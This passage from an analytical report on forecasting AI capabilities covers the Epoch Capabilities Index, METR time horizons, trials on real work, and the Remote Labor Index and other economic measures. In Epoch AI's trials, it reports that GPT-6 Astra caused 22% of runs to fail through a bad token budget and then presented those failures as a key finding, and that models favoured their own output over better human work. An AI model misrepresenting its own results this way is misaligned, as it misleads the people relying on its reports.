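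The sample included few leading models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so small differences in the table mean little. The results provide no direct evidence about ten-year forecasts.

Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts for January 2026 on models' release dates and Elo ratings, partly because most leading developers no longer published their compute. They predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench. The actual scores at the end of 2025 were 80.9% and 82%. The enthusiasts who responded to the AI Digest had predicted 88% and 62%. Both the fitted curve and the respondents were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, by nearly the same amounts as each other.

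The shortage of compute figures has worsened. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) looked for training compute estimates for 27 closed models and found none for 19, including every 2026 model in the sample. Only seven models had both a compute estimate and a time horizon from METR.

Forecasting from dates has its own weakness, because a forecast based on the calendar would not change if growth in compute slowed, while one based on compute would. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) tested whether compute predicts progress well enough for this purpose on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but hardly at all in training method. A straight line relating the logarithm of compute to the logarithm of the time horizon was reasonably accurate over about four orders of magnitude. The researchers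 left the smallest Qwen model out of one comparison because the next one up already scored close to the floor set by guessing.

Predictions of pass rates were useful over a shorter range. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less compute to predict how often a model trained with more would solve problems. The forecasts were useful only when the smaller models were within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. Beyond that range, errors grew and the fitted curve became unreliable. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, compute increases by two orders of magnitude in a little under three years.

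## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the lack of a common scale

Forecasters need a scale for ability before they can convert compute into ability, and benchmark percentages make a poor one. A ten-point difference on one test can't be compared with a ten-point difference on another, or even with one at a different part of the same test's range.

Epoch AI uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to put models on a common scale, giving each model one number based on its scores on many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues adapted the method from item response theory, the branch of statistics that exam boards use to compare pupils who took different tests.

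### One curve for every test

Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-curve used earlier for scores near the floor. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%.

The slope, α, depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and models go from answering almost none correctly to answering almost all correctly within a narrow range of capability. If some are easy and others hard, α is smaller and the benchmark stays useful for longer.

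Running the formula backwards turns a score s into a distance from the test's difficulty:

α(C − D) = ln(s / (1 − s))

On a test with α = 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the test's difficulty and a model that scores 88% is two units above it, so the models are three units apart. On the same test, going from 45% to 55% requires a gain of 0.4 units in capability, while going from 85% to 95% requires 1.2.

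### Joining two tests

The method connects tests through models that have taken more than one of them. In this made-up example, both tests have a slope of 1, and the new test is three units harder than the old one.

| Model | Capability | Old test (D = 1) | New test (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 27% | 2% |
| Q | 3 | 88% | 27% |
| R | 6 | 99% | 88% |

Suppose P took only the old test, R took only the new one, and Q took both. The old test places Q three units above P, and the new test places Q three units below R, so R is six units above P even though they never took the same test. If Q had scored 99.9% on the old test, this link would be almost worthless, because one more or one fewer wrong answer would move Q a long way up or down the scale.

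In practice the slopes are unknown too, so each link needs several models. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 that a complete table would have held. They left out any model with fewer than four benchmark results, then used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores.

Many different sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fit the scores equally well. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, a common-sense reasoning test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

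For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the paper's units they score 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit equals about 24 index points. GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public scale and 46% higher on the paper's scale. Neither percentage is meaningful, because the index is at best an interval scale.

### The trend and what followed

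Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That yearly gain is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or about 13 points on the public index. Their calculation used no dates, so the method did not force the models onto a straight line. By extending the line, they projected that the best models would reach about 4.4 units by October 2028.

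The forecast has done well so far. According to Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, the frontier rose 12.5 points in ten months, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The paper's trend implied a gain of about 11 points over that period. No model released by mid-August scored higher than Claude Fable 5, so the frontier was then about two points below Epoch AI's updated trend line, but still within its 90% prediction interval.

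The difficulty estimates were less reliable for the hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues rated these tests well beyond the ability of the best models of late 2025, but warned that they had probably overestimated the difficulty. Nearly all models scored close to zero on them, and the curve is so flat there that a hard test and an impossible one produce nearly the same scores.

One of those tests was FrontierMath Tier 4, which models have since saturated. GPT-5.4 Pro, with an index score of 158.6, scored 38% on the original version, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with an index score of 161.1, scored 83% on the corrected version. A test's difficulty is the index score at which a model would get 50%, so Tier 4's was about 9 to 11 points above GPT-5's score, or eight to ten months of progress at the paper's rate. This estimate is rough because the two results come from different versions of the test.

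Scores on a common scale are still noisy. Claude Fable 5's 90% confidence interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equivalent to about half a year of progress, and it overlaps with those of GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The index shows clearly that all four models are better than GPT-5, but it isn't precise enough to show which of them is best.

### A scale measured in working time

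The ECI's main rival is METR's time horizon, which has a unit that everyone knows. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

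ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here t is the length of the task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and a and b vary from model to model. The 50% time horizon is the task length that makes the right-hand side zero, which is 2^(a/b).

For example, a model with a one-hour horizon and a b of 0.6 has log-odds of −1.2 on a four-hour task, which is two doublings longer, so its chance of success is 23%. Its chance is 77% on a 15-minute task, and its 80% horizon is only about 12 minutes.

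People often misread these figures. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so the model doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

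METR timed people who were new to each project, on tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. It therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

### Horizons of a working week

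A time horizon has no maximum value, but measuring a long one requires long tasks, and by early 2026 METR was running out of them. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the rest. When it corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, the measured horizons of recent models fell by as much as 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. METR (2026) explained that results become more sensitive to curve-fitting choices as a set of tasks saturates. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

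METR's November 2026 update, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to early 2025 it doubled about every seven months.

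The models did much worse at work that requires judgment, so one figure in hours can't describe their ability at both kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

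The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post from late November, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong as well, but the published data are not enough to check this.

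### Is every tenfold increase the same?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption in October with METR's earlier data, covering 228 tasks and 26 models. The paper replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), which was the same for all 26 models and could be steep in some places and flat in others.

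The result was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI, whatever their length. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a model's horizon tenfold, from 3 minutes to 30, while another tenfold increase, to five hours, required a much larger gain. On all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used, the flexible curve also predicted results on tasks it had not been fitted to more accurately than the best of METR's own versions.

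They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They were also surprised to find that, after rescaling, METR's published horizons closely matched their estimates of the models' underlying ability, and did so better than their own corrected horizons. METR's graph may be a good measure of ability on software tasks, even though its axis label is somewhat misleading.

This is reassuring about the past, but less so about forecasts. METR's earlier tasks went up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate with length. If there is another range where difficulty barely rises, for example between a week and a month, horizons could grow quickly across it with little real progress.

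The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion from capability to time horizon using about 60% of the models with known horizons, then tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it estimated that a gain of about five index points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

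### The curve decides the distances

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that a gain of ten points should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Benchmark scores can't establish this by themselves, because the distances depend on the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve because it is simple and because scores do tend to follow S-shaped paths as compute increases. Other S-shaped curves would give different distances between the same three scores:

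| Curve | From 27% to 50% | From 50% to 88% | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic: 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Slow start: 1 − exp(−e^x) | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Slow finish: exp(−e^(−x)) | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |

All three curves rank the models identically. With enough scores, a statistician can reject some curves, but only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from its position and slope. There is no obvious reason why a set of mathematics problems and a set of software repairs should share a shape. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, the scores determine only the order of the models.

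Changing the curve can also change the shape of a trend. Let K = e^C and E = e^D. The formula

score = 1 / (1 + (E / K)^α)

then predicts exactly the same scores as the original one. But a frontier that gains 0.55 units a year in C grows by 73% a year in K. The same results show steady progress on one graph and exponential progress on the other, and no benchmark score could ever favour either.

The ECI and the time horizon are related in just this way. Ho and colleagues' conversion is

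horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

so a straight line on the index becomes an exponential in minutes. Someone who looks at the index sees steady improvement, and someone who looks at METR's graph sees an explosion, though both may be looking at the same progress.

Minutes form a ratio scale, but that does not make them a better measure of capability than the index. If minutes measured capability, every doubling would be as big an advance as all the progress before it. At the current pace, the past four months would have contributed more than the whole earlier history of AI, which few people would accept. Taking the logarithm of minutes avoids this conclusion, but it produces a scale much like the index.

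The index's unit would have a clear meaning if all benchmarks had a slope of 1. Each extra unit of capability would then multiply the odds of a right answer by e, or about 2.7, on every test. Real benchmarks have different slopes, so an extra unit multiplies the odds by more on some than on others. Even with equal slopes, the scale would measure only success at test questions. Two models with equal index scores can still differ a good deal in the work they do.

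### Tests made to fit the models

People write new benchmarks with current models in mind, as they did with Tier 4. They also choose subjects in which models are improving, because a test that fails to separate the leading models attracts little interest. The choice of tests therefore changes along with the models the index is supposed to measure.

This matters most for claims that progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and by 14 for reasoning models, the first of which appeared in September 2024. Around the same time, benchmark makers began publishing many more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models best. Some of the acceleration may come from this shift in the tests.

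Ho and colleagues also looked for an acceleration. They found a break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. When they tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI has found a similar break in some other measures, and METR's doubling time also shortened in 2024, which is some evidence of a real change. The evidence would be stronger if the measures were independent. But METR's shortest tasks are single steps of software work and its longer ones require many steps, so its set of tasks also shifts towards reasoning as models improve.

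Similar comparisons now feature in the argument over whether AI is already speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the question with access to internal evidence, though Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's progress on the ECI has roughly doubled since October 2025.

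Epoch AI's public scores give a smaller figure. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, up to Claude Fable 5. Extending the second period to Claude Opus 5, which was released six weeks later and scored slightly lower, reduces the ratio to 1.4. Anthropic's own version of the index uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. All these ratios assume that a one-point gain represents the same improvement in capability at 130 as at 160.

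### Epoch AI's case for the index

At the launch, Epoch AI argued that the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark and can follow trends for longer than any single benchmark can. The index also takes little work to produce because it combines existing results, and its rankings broadly match what users of the models report. Epoch AI doesn't claim that an index score means much by itself.

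Treating capability as a single number has some empirical support, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them, and 0.68 between those from different subject areas. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues' formula explained 81% of the variation in scores.

The exceptions are mostly specialised models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified but worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from 2023, scores 95.6 on the index, slightly below LLaMA-7B, a general model about a fifth of its size. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index can underrate specialised models.

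Each subject's weight is also partly accidental. Ho and colleagues use one overall score per benchmark because results for individual questions are often unavailable. If the makers of a mathematics test had published the same questions as two smaller tests, mathematics would count for twice as much.

In a long-run forecast, the objections to the index weaken claims about acceleration most and comparisons between distant models least. Any reasonable curve will put GPT-4 well below GPT-5 and GPT-5 well below Claude Fable 5. No benchmark percentage could have covered that whole range, but the index did, and it predicted the next ten months to within two points. It can't yet reliably show whether the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 was larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

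### A true ratio scale for effort

Compute, unlike the index, has a true ratio scale, but it measures effort. To get from effort to ability, Ho and colleagues used

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k measures the return on extra compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained in a consistent way, and got an average of 0.168. Doubling the compute therefore adds about 0.12 units, or three index points, whether the starting point is 10²² FLOP or 10²⁵.

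The equation also gives the index some outside support. If capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, equal steps on the index correspond to equal multiples of compute, which people can count. A year's progress at the frontier then equals the gain from a 26-fold increase in compute with algorithms held fixed. But the evidence comes from only 12 models, and k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 between families, so the figure could be anywhere from about 16-fold to nearly 100-fold.

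Comparing compute between years is harder still, because algorithms improve. Among the frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

every year. By this estimate, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year, slightly more than half of all progress. Ho and colleagues' range for the factor runs from 1 to 50. The estimate also assumes that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally, which they lacked the data to check, and training on test-like material probably inflates it, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for other estimates of this kind.

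Effective compute corrects for better algorithms and so puts models from 2019 and 2036 on one scale, but the correction is based on benchmark scores and is open to the same doubts. The correction also compounds. Over ten years, the fourfold annual gain estimated for the Llama 2 family multiplies effective compute by about a million, while the twentyfold gain estimated for Llama 3.1 multiplies it by about ten trillion.

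## Benchmark scores and economic value in trials on real work

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models lead the Epoch Capabilities Index and are nearly tied on it, so a forecaster who followed only the index would have expected them to be about equally useful.

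### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI had run an earlier round in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each got their own workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

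Staff graded the results by hand, using a rubric that listed what they would require from a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met mostly the easier rubric items. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised each piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

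The models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at work that called for judgment. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

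In November, models given research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have models check each other. The best results came in data-centre research, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor but not an employee.

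With only 11 tasks and one attempt at each, three or four tasks could account for the 17-point difference in the average, and nobody can tell how much a second attempt would have changed it. The lead was also new, since Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had tied at 65% in October, with index scores of 166 and 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2 a record index score of 174. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved greatly at Epoch AI's work within weeks and OpenAI's didn't improve at all, although both companies' models stayed near the top of the index.

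The finding that no model passed any task also understates what models can do. Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, the test will keep showing few passes even as AI takes over more of the work. Forecasts based on the test would need to count the removed tasks too.

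Before these rounds, Anson Ho, the lead author of the paper behind the index, had tried to automate his own job. The models failed all of his tasks, and he predicted that they would no longer fail all of them by the end of the decade. Epoch AI presented his trial as a method other workplaces could copy by choosing tasks that people really do and retesting models on them at regular intervals.

### METR's trials with software developers

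Epoch AI tested models working alone. METR wanted to know whether AI helps people who already know their job well.

From February to June 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. They listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most small enough to finish in an hour or two. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

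The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. After the trial, they still believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the trial had so few developers, and METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is more certain, since even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% time saving.

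Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored well at the time on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks also come from open-source projects. That score is compatible with the trial's result, because a solution gets full marks on the benchmark if it passes hidden tests, whereas a maintainer also cares about style, documentation and how a change fits the rest of the code. The developers in the trial also knew their projects so well that AI could help them less than it would help a newcomer.

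METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
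| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate has moved from a slowdown to a probable speed-up, although both of the later intervals include zero. METR believes that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its new data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

But many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they might have to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

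Missing tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose AI halves the time for a third of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the tasks are equally long, the true saving is about 17%, but if the developer submits only the tasks where AI made no difference, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It also had trouble measuring how long tasks took, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

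*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speed-up of 6% for the whole sample and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most had an estimated speed-up of 25%. So the developers had some idea of where AI would help, but the measured gain was modest even on the tasks where they expected a large one. These estimates are a rough guide to the speed-up on the tasks they withheld, but those tasks may have been different.

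METR is now considering shorter, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and data on how developers work outside any experiment. Epoch AI has tried the last approach with the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It took 7,524 changes merged between April 2025 and June 2026 and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each one. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this estimate. Such output is an unreliable measure of productivity, however, because there is no comparison group and AI can make code longer without making it more useful.

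Trials on real work evidently become less useful as measures over time, as benchmarks do. METR's trial design began to fail when developers came to rely on AI too much to work without it on half their tasks.

### Why a higher score may be worth little

Hong and colleagues give two reasons, besides training models for the test, why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's economic impact. Test makers often compare new models with old ones rather than with a person doing a job, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade.

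The preference for easy grading greatly limits what a test can include. A program can grade an answer only if the question contains everything needed to determine whether it is right. Most jobs involve some work such as finding out what the client really wants, learning why a colleague did something oddly two years ago, or agreeing on a change with the people it will affect. A test maker has to remove most of this to make the task gradeable.

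Checking also costs time. Suppose a person needs T hours to do a task and c hours to check an AI's attempt at it, and the attempt is acceptable with probability q. If the person redoes every failed attempt from scratch, the expected time with AI is

c + (1 − q)T

This is less than T only when q is greater than c/T. If a ten-hour programming task comes with automatic tests and takes half an hour to check, AI saves time if more than 5% of its attempts succeed. If a ten-hour research plan takes six hours to check, more than 60% have to succeed. The formula is crude because it ignores the time spent writing instructions for the model and the fact that people can often repair a failed attempt, but it shows why the same success rate can be valuable in one job and useless in another.

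On a benchmark, c is close to zero for the person reading the score, because the test makers have already written the answer key. Every additional success therefore counts as a gain. At work, a model that succeeds somewhat more often may save nothing until it crosses the threshold, and then save a great deal. Forecasters who extrapolate from small economic effects could therefore underestimate later gains, much as those who extrapolated from MATH scores near zero did.

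### A benchmark made from paid jobs

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, comes much closer to the labour market. It consists of 240 projects, most of them from freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web development. Each project includes the client's original brief and the professional's finished work. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

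At launch the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Scale AI reported that it earned $1,720. Clients had paid more than $140,000 for all the projects, so Manus earned only a little over 1% of the money available and must have succeeded mainly on the cheaper ones. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% fell short of a professional standard, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with videos cut short, source files missing or folders left empty.

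Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from mid-2026, gives much higher scores:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |

Some of the improvement came from better software around the models. With 240 projects, the standard error of Fable 5's score is about 2.4 points, so its lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real. The gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. Under the checking formula, a 15.8% success rate saves a client time only if checking takes less than about a sixth as long as doing the project.

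These scores have a clearer economic meaning than exam scores, and counting the dollars earned puts them on a ratio scale. But the dollar amounts won't keep their meaning for long, because clients will stop paying the old price for a kind of project once AI can do it. The index is still a fixed set of tasks, with a floor and a ceiling. Its projects also leave out much of what goes on inside a company, because a freelancer starts with a written brief and often works alone.

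### Merali's experiments with training compute

The economist Ali Merali tested whether compute predicts economic value by giving professionals models trained with different amounts of compute and measuring how the professionals worked.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, with one of 13 language models or with no model. For each tenfold increase in a model's training compute, the translators finished 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Their earnings per minute, which included bonuses for good work, rose by 16.1%. The gain in speed was four times as large for less skilled translators as for more skilled ones.

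Those gains are steady but require large increases in compute. Doubling a translator's speed would take between five and six tenfold increases, or several hundred thousand times the compute. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, the compute used in the largest training runs takes about 17 months to grow tenfold.

Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2025) extended the method to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by 8%. He attributed 56% of the gain to more compute and 44% to better algorithms. Analytical tasks benefited more than tasks that required tool use and several steps.

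If an 8% annual saving continued for ten years, a task that took an hour at the start would take about 26 minutes at the end. That is a big change for an economy, but it is far slower than the growth of METR's time horizons. Which trend matters depends on the forecaster's question. The time saved by a person working with AI can never exceed 100%, and the experiment provides little evidence about jobs that AI can do alone.

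The experiments are good evidence that compute is related to useful work as well as to prediction loss. Random assignment means the translators who got the stronger models weren't simply better translators. But Merali couldn't randomly assign compute to the models. A newer model usually has more compute, better algorithms and more careful training after the main run, so some of the 12.3% attributed to compute in the translation study probably came from the other improvements. The later study tries to separate compute from algorithms, but 13 models is a small sample for that purpose, however many people use them.

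The tasks were short and had clear instructions and gradeable results, as benchmark tasks do. A forecaster using either Merali's trend or SWE-bench Verified scores would have expected some speed-up for METR's developers in early 2025, and would have been wrong about that group. Outsiders can't check whether training compute would have predicted the 17-point gap in Epoch AI's test, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish that figure for their models.

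### Do buyers follow the scores?

Some of the best evidence that benchmark scores reflect economic value comes from which models people pay for. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies and can switch between them by changing one line of code. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) followed 358 model versions there from February 2024 to October 2026 and measured each version's capability from its benchmark results, using a method much like the one behind Epoch AI's index.

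A leading model version lost half of its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and had about 4% of that share left a year later. The model did not change in that time, and its price seldom did. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share.

In a standard model of consumer choice, a version's share is proportional to e^(βC − γp), where C is capability, p is a measure of price, and β and γ show how strongly buyers respond to each. If a version's own capability and price stay fixed while its rivals improve, its share shrinks at the rate

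β × g

where g is the average growth in rivals' capability, weighted by their market shares. Zhang and colleagues estimated β from buyers' choices and used it to predict how fast versions lose share in 12 kinds of use. The predictions were right on average, including on data they hadn't used for the estimate. The effect of capability also remained when they allowed for differences between companies, such as the strength of a brand.

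So benchmark scores, despite their faults, contain information that buyers act on. Part of the link between scores and buyers' choices may be circular, since buyers can read the leaderboards and try whichever model has just come top. But that seems unlikely to explain all of it, because a developer who pays for every token has good reason to switch back if the new model does worse.

The link is much stronger for some uses than for others. In programming, which makes up half of the classified traffic, a leading version loses half its share in nine weeks. In role-play this takes seven months, and in translation the share doesn't decline. Merali's translators worked faster with stronger models, yet OpenRouter's translation customers don't seem to switch to them. This may be because his experiment included much weaker models, while today's customers already have one that is good enough for their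 purpose. If so, further gains in benchmark scores or compute would add little value in translation, though they would still matter in programming.

OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy. They don't include large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably change models more slowly. A version's share can also fall much faster than its revenue, because the marketplace is growing. It grew about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year, and the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than before.

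Economists who want to measure how fast AI is getting cheaper need more than a ranking of models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. The list prices of individual models hardly changed, and almost all the decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price.

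Zhu then removed six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination. The ranking of models barely changed (the correlation was 0.998), but the estimated annual fall in the logarithm of price shrank by 0.40 and 0.51 under two of his three methods of handling measurement error. For comparison, his main estimate of the whole annual fall, which used the third method, was 0.51. Contamination can therefore greatly change the estimated rate of progress even when it barely affects which model a buyer would choose.

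What a buyer pays for a finished job also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and some models use far more than others. Zhu tried to estimate the price per completed task at constant capability, but had too little data to tell whether it had fallen.

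## The biological anchors forecast and what compute left out

Garfinkel had doubted that anyone could convincingly estimate from the human brain how much compute a human-level AI would need. Cotra (2020) tried to do so for Open Philanthropy in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Her model gave a median date in the early 2050s for transformative AI (TAI). Six years later, her assumptions about spending and chip prices look good, but most forecasters think her date is decades too late. Her date was so late mainly because of one number she took from a benchmark.

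In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra defined "transformative" AI as AI that would make the world economy double every two and a half years, instead of about every 25. Her forecast is for the year when some developer could afford to train a single model that would have this effect if it were copied and used everywhere, which is not necessarily the year when growth would speed up.

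### From brains to operations

Cotra started with her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, each synapse fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten operations. She allowed an AI ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ operations a second. She reasoned that a transformative model could probably manage with a bit less than a person's full abilities, but that engineered devices tend to be less efficient than natural ones. Her example was the camera, which is bulkier than an eye and has fewer pixels.

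That is the cost of running the model. For the much larger cost of training it, she used

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

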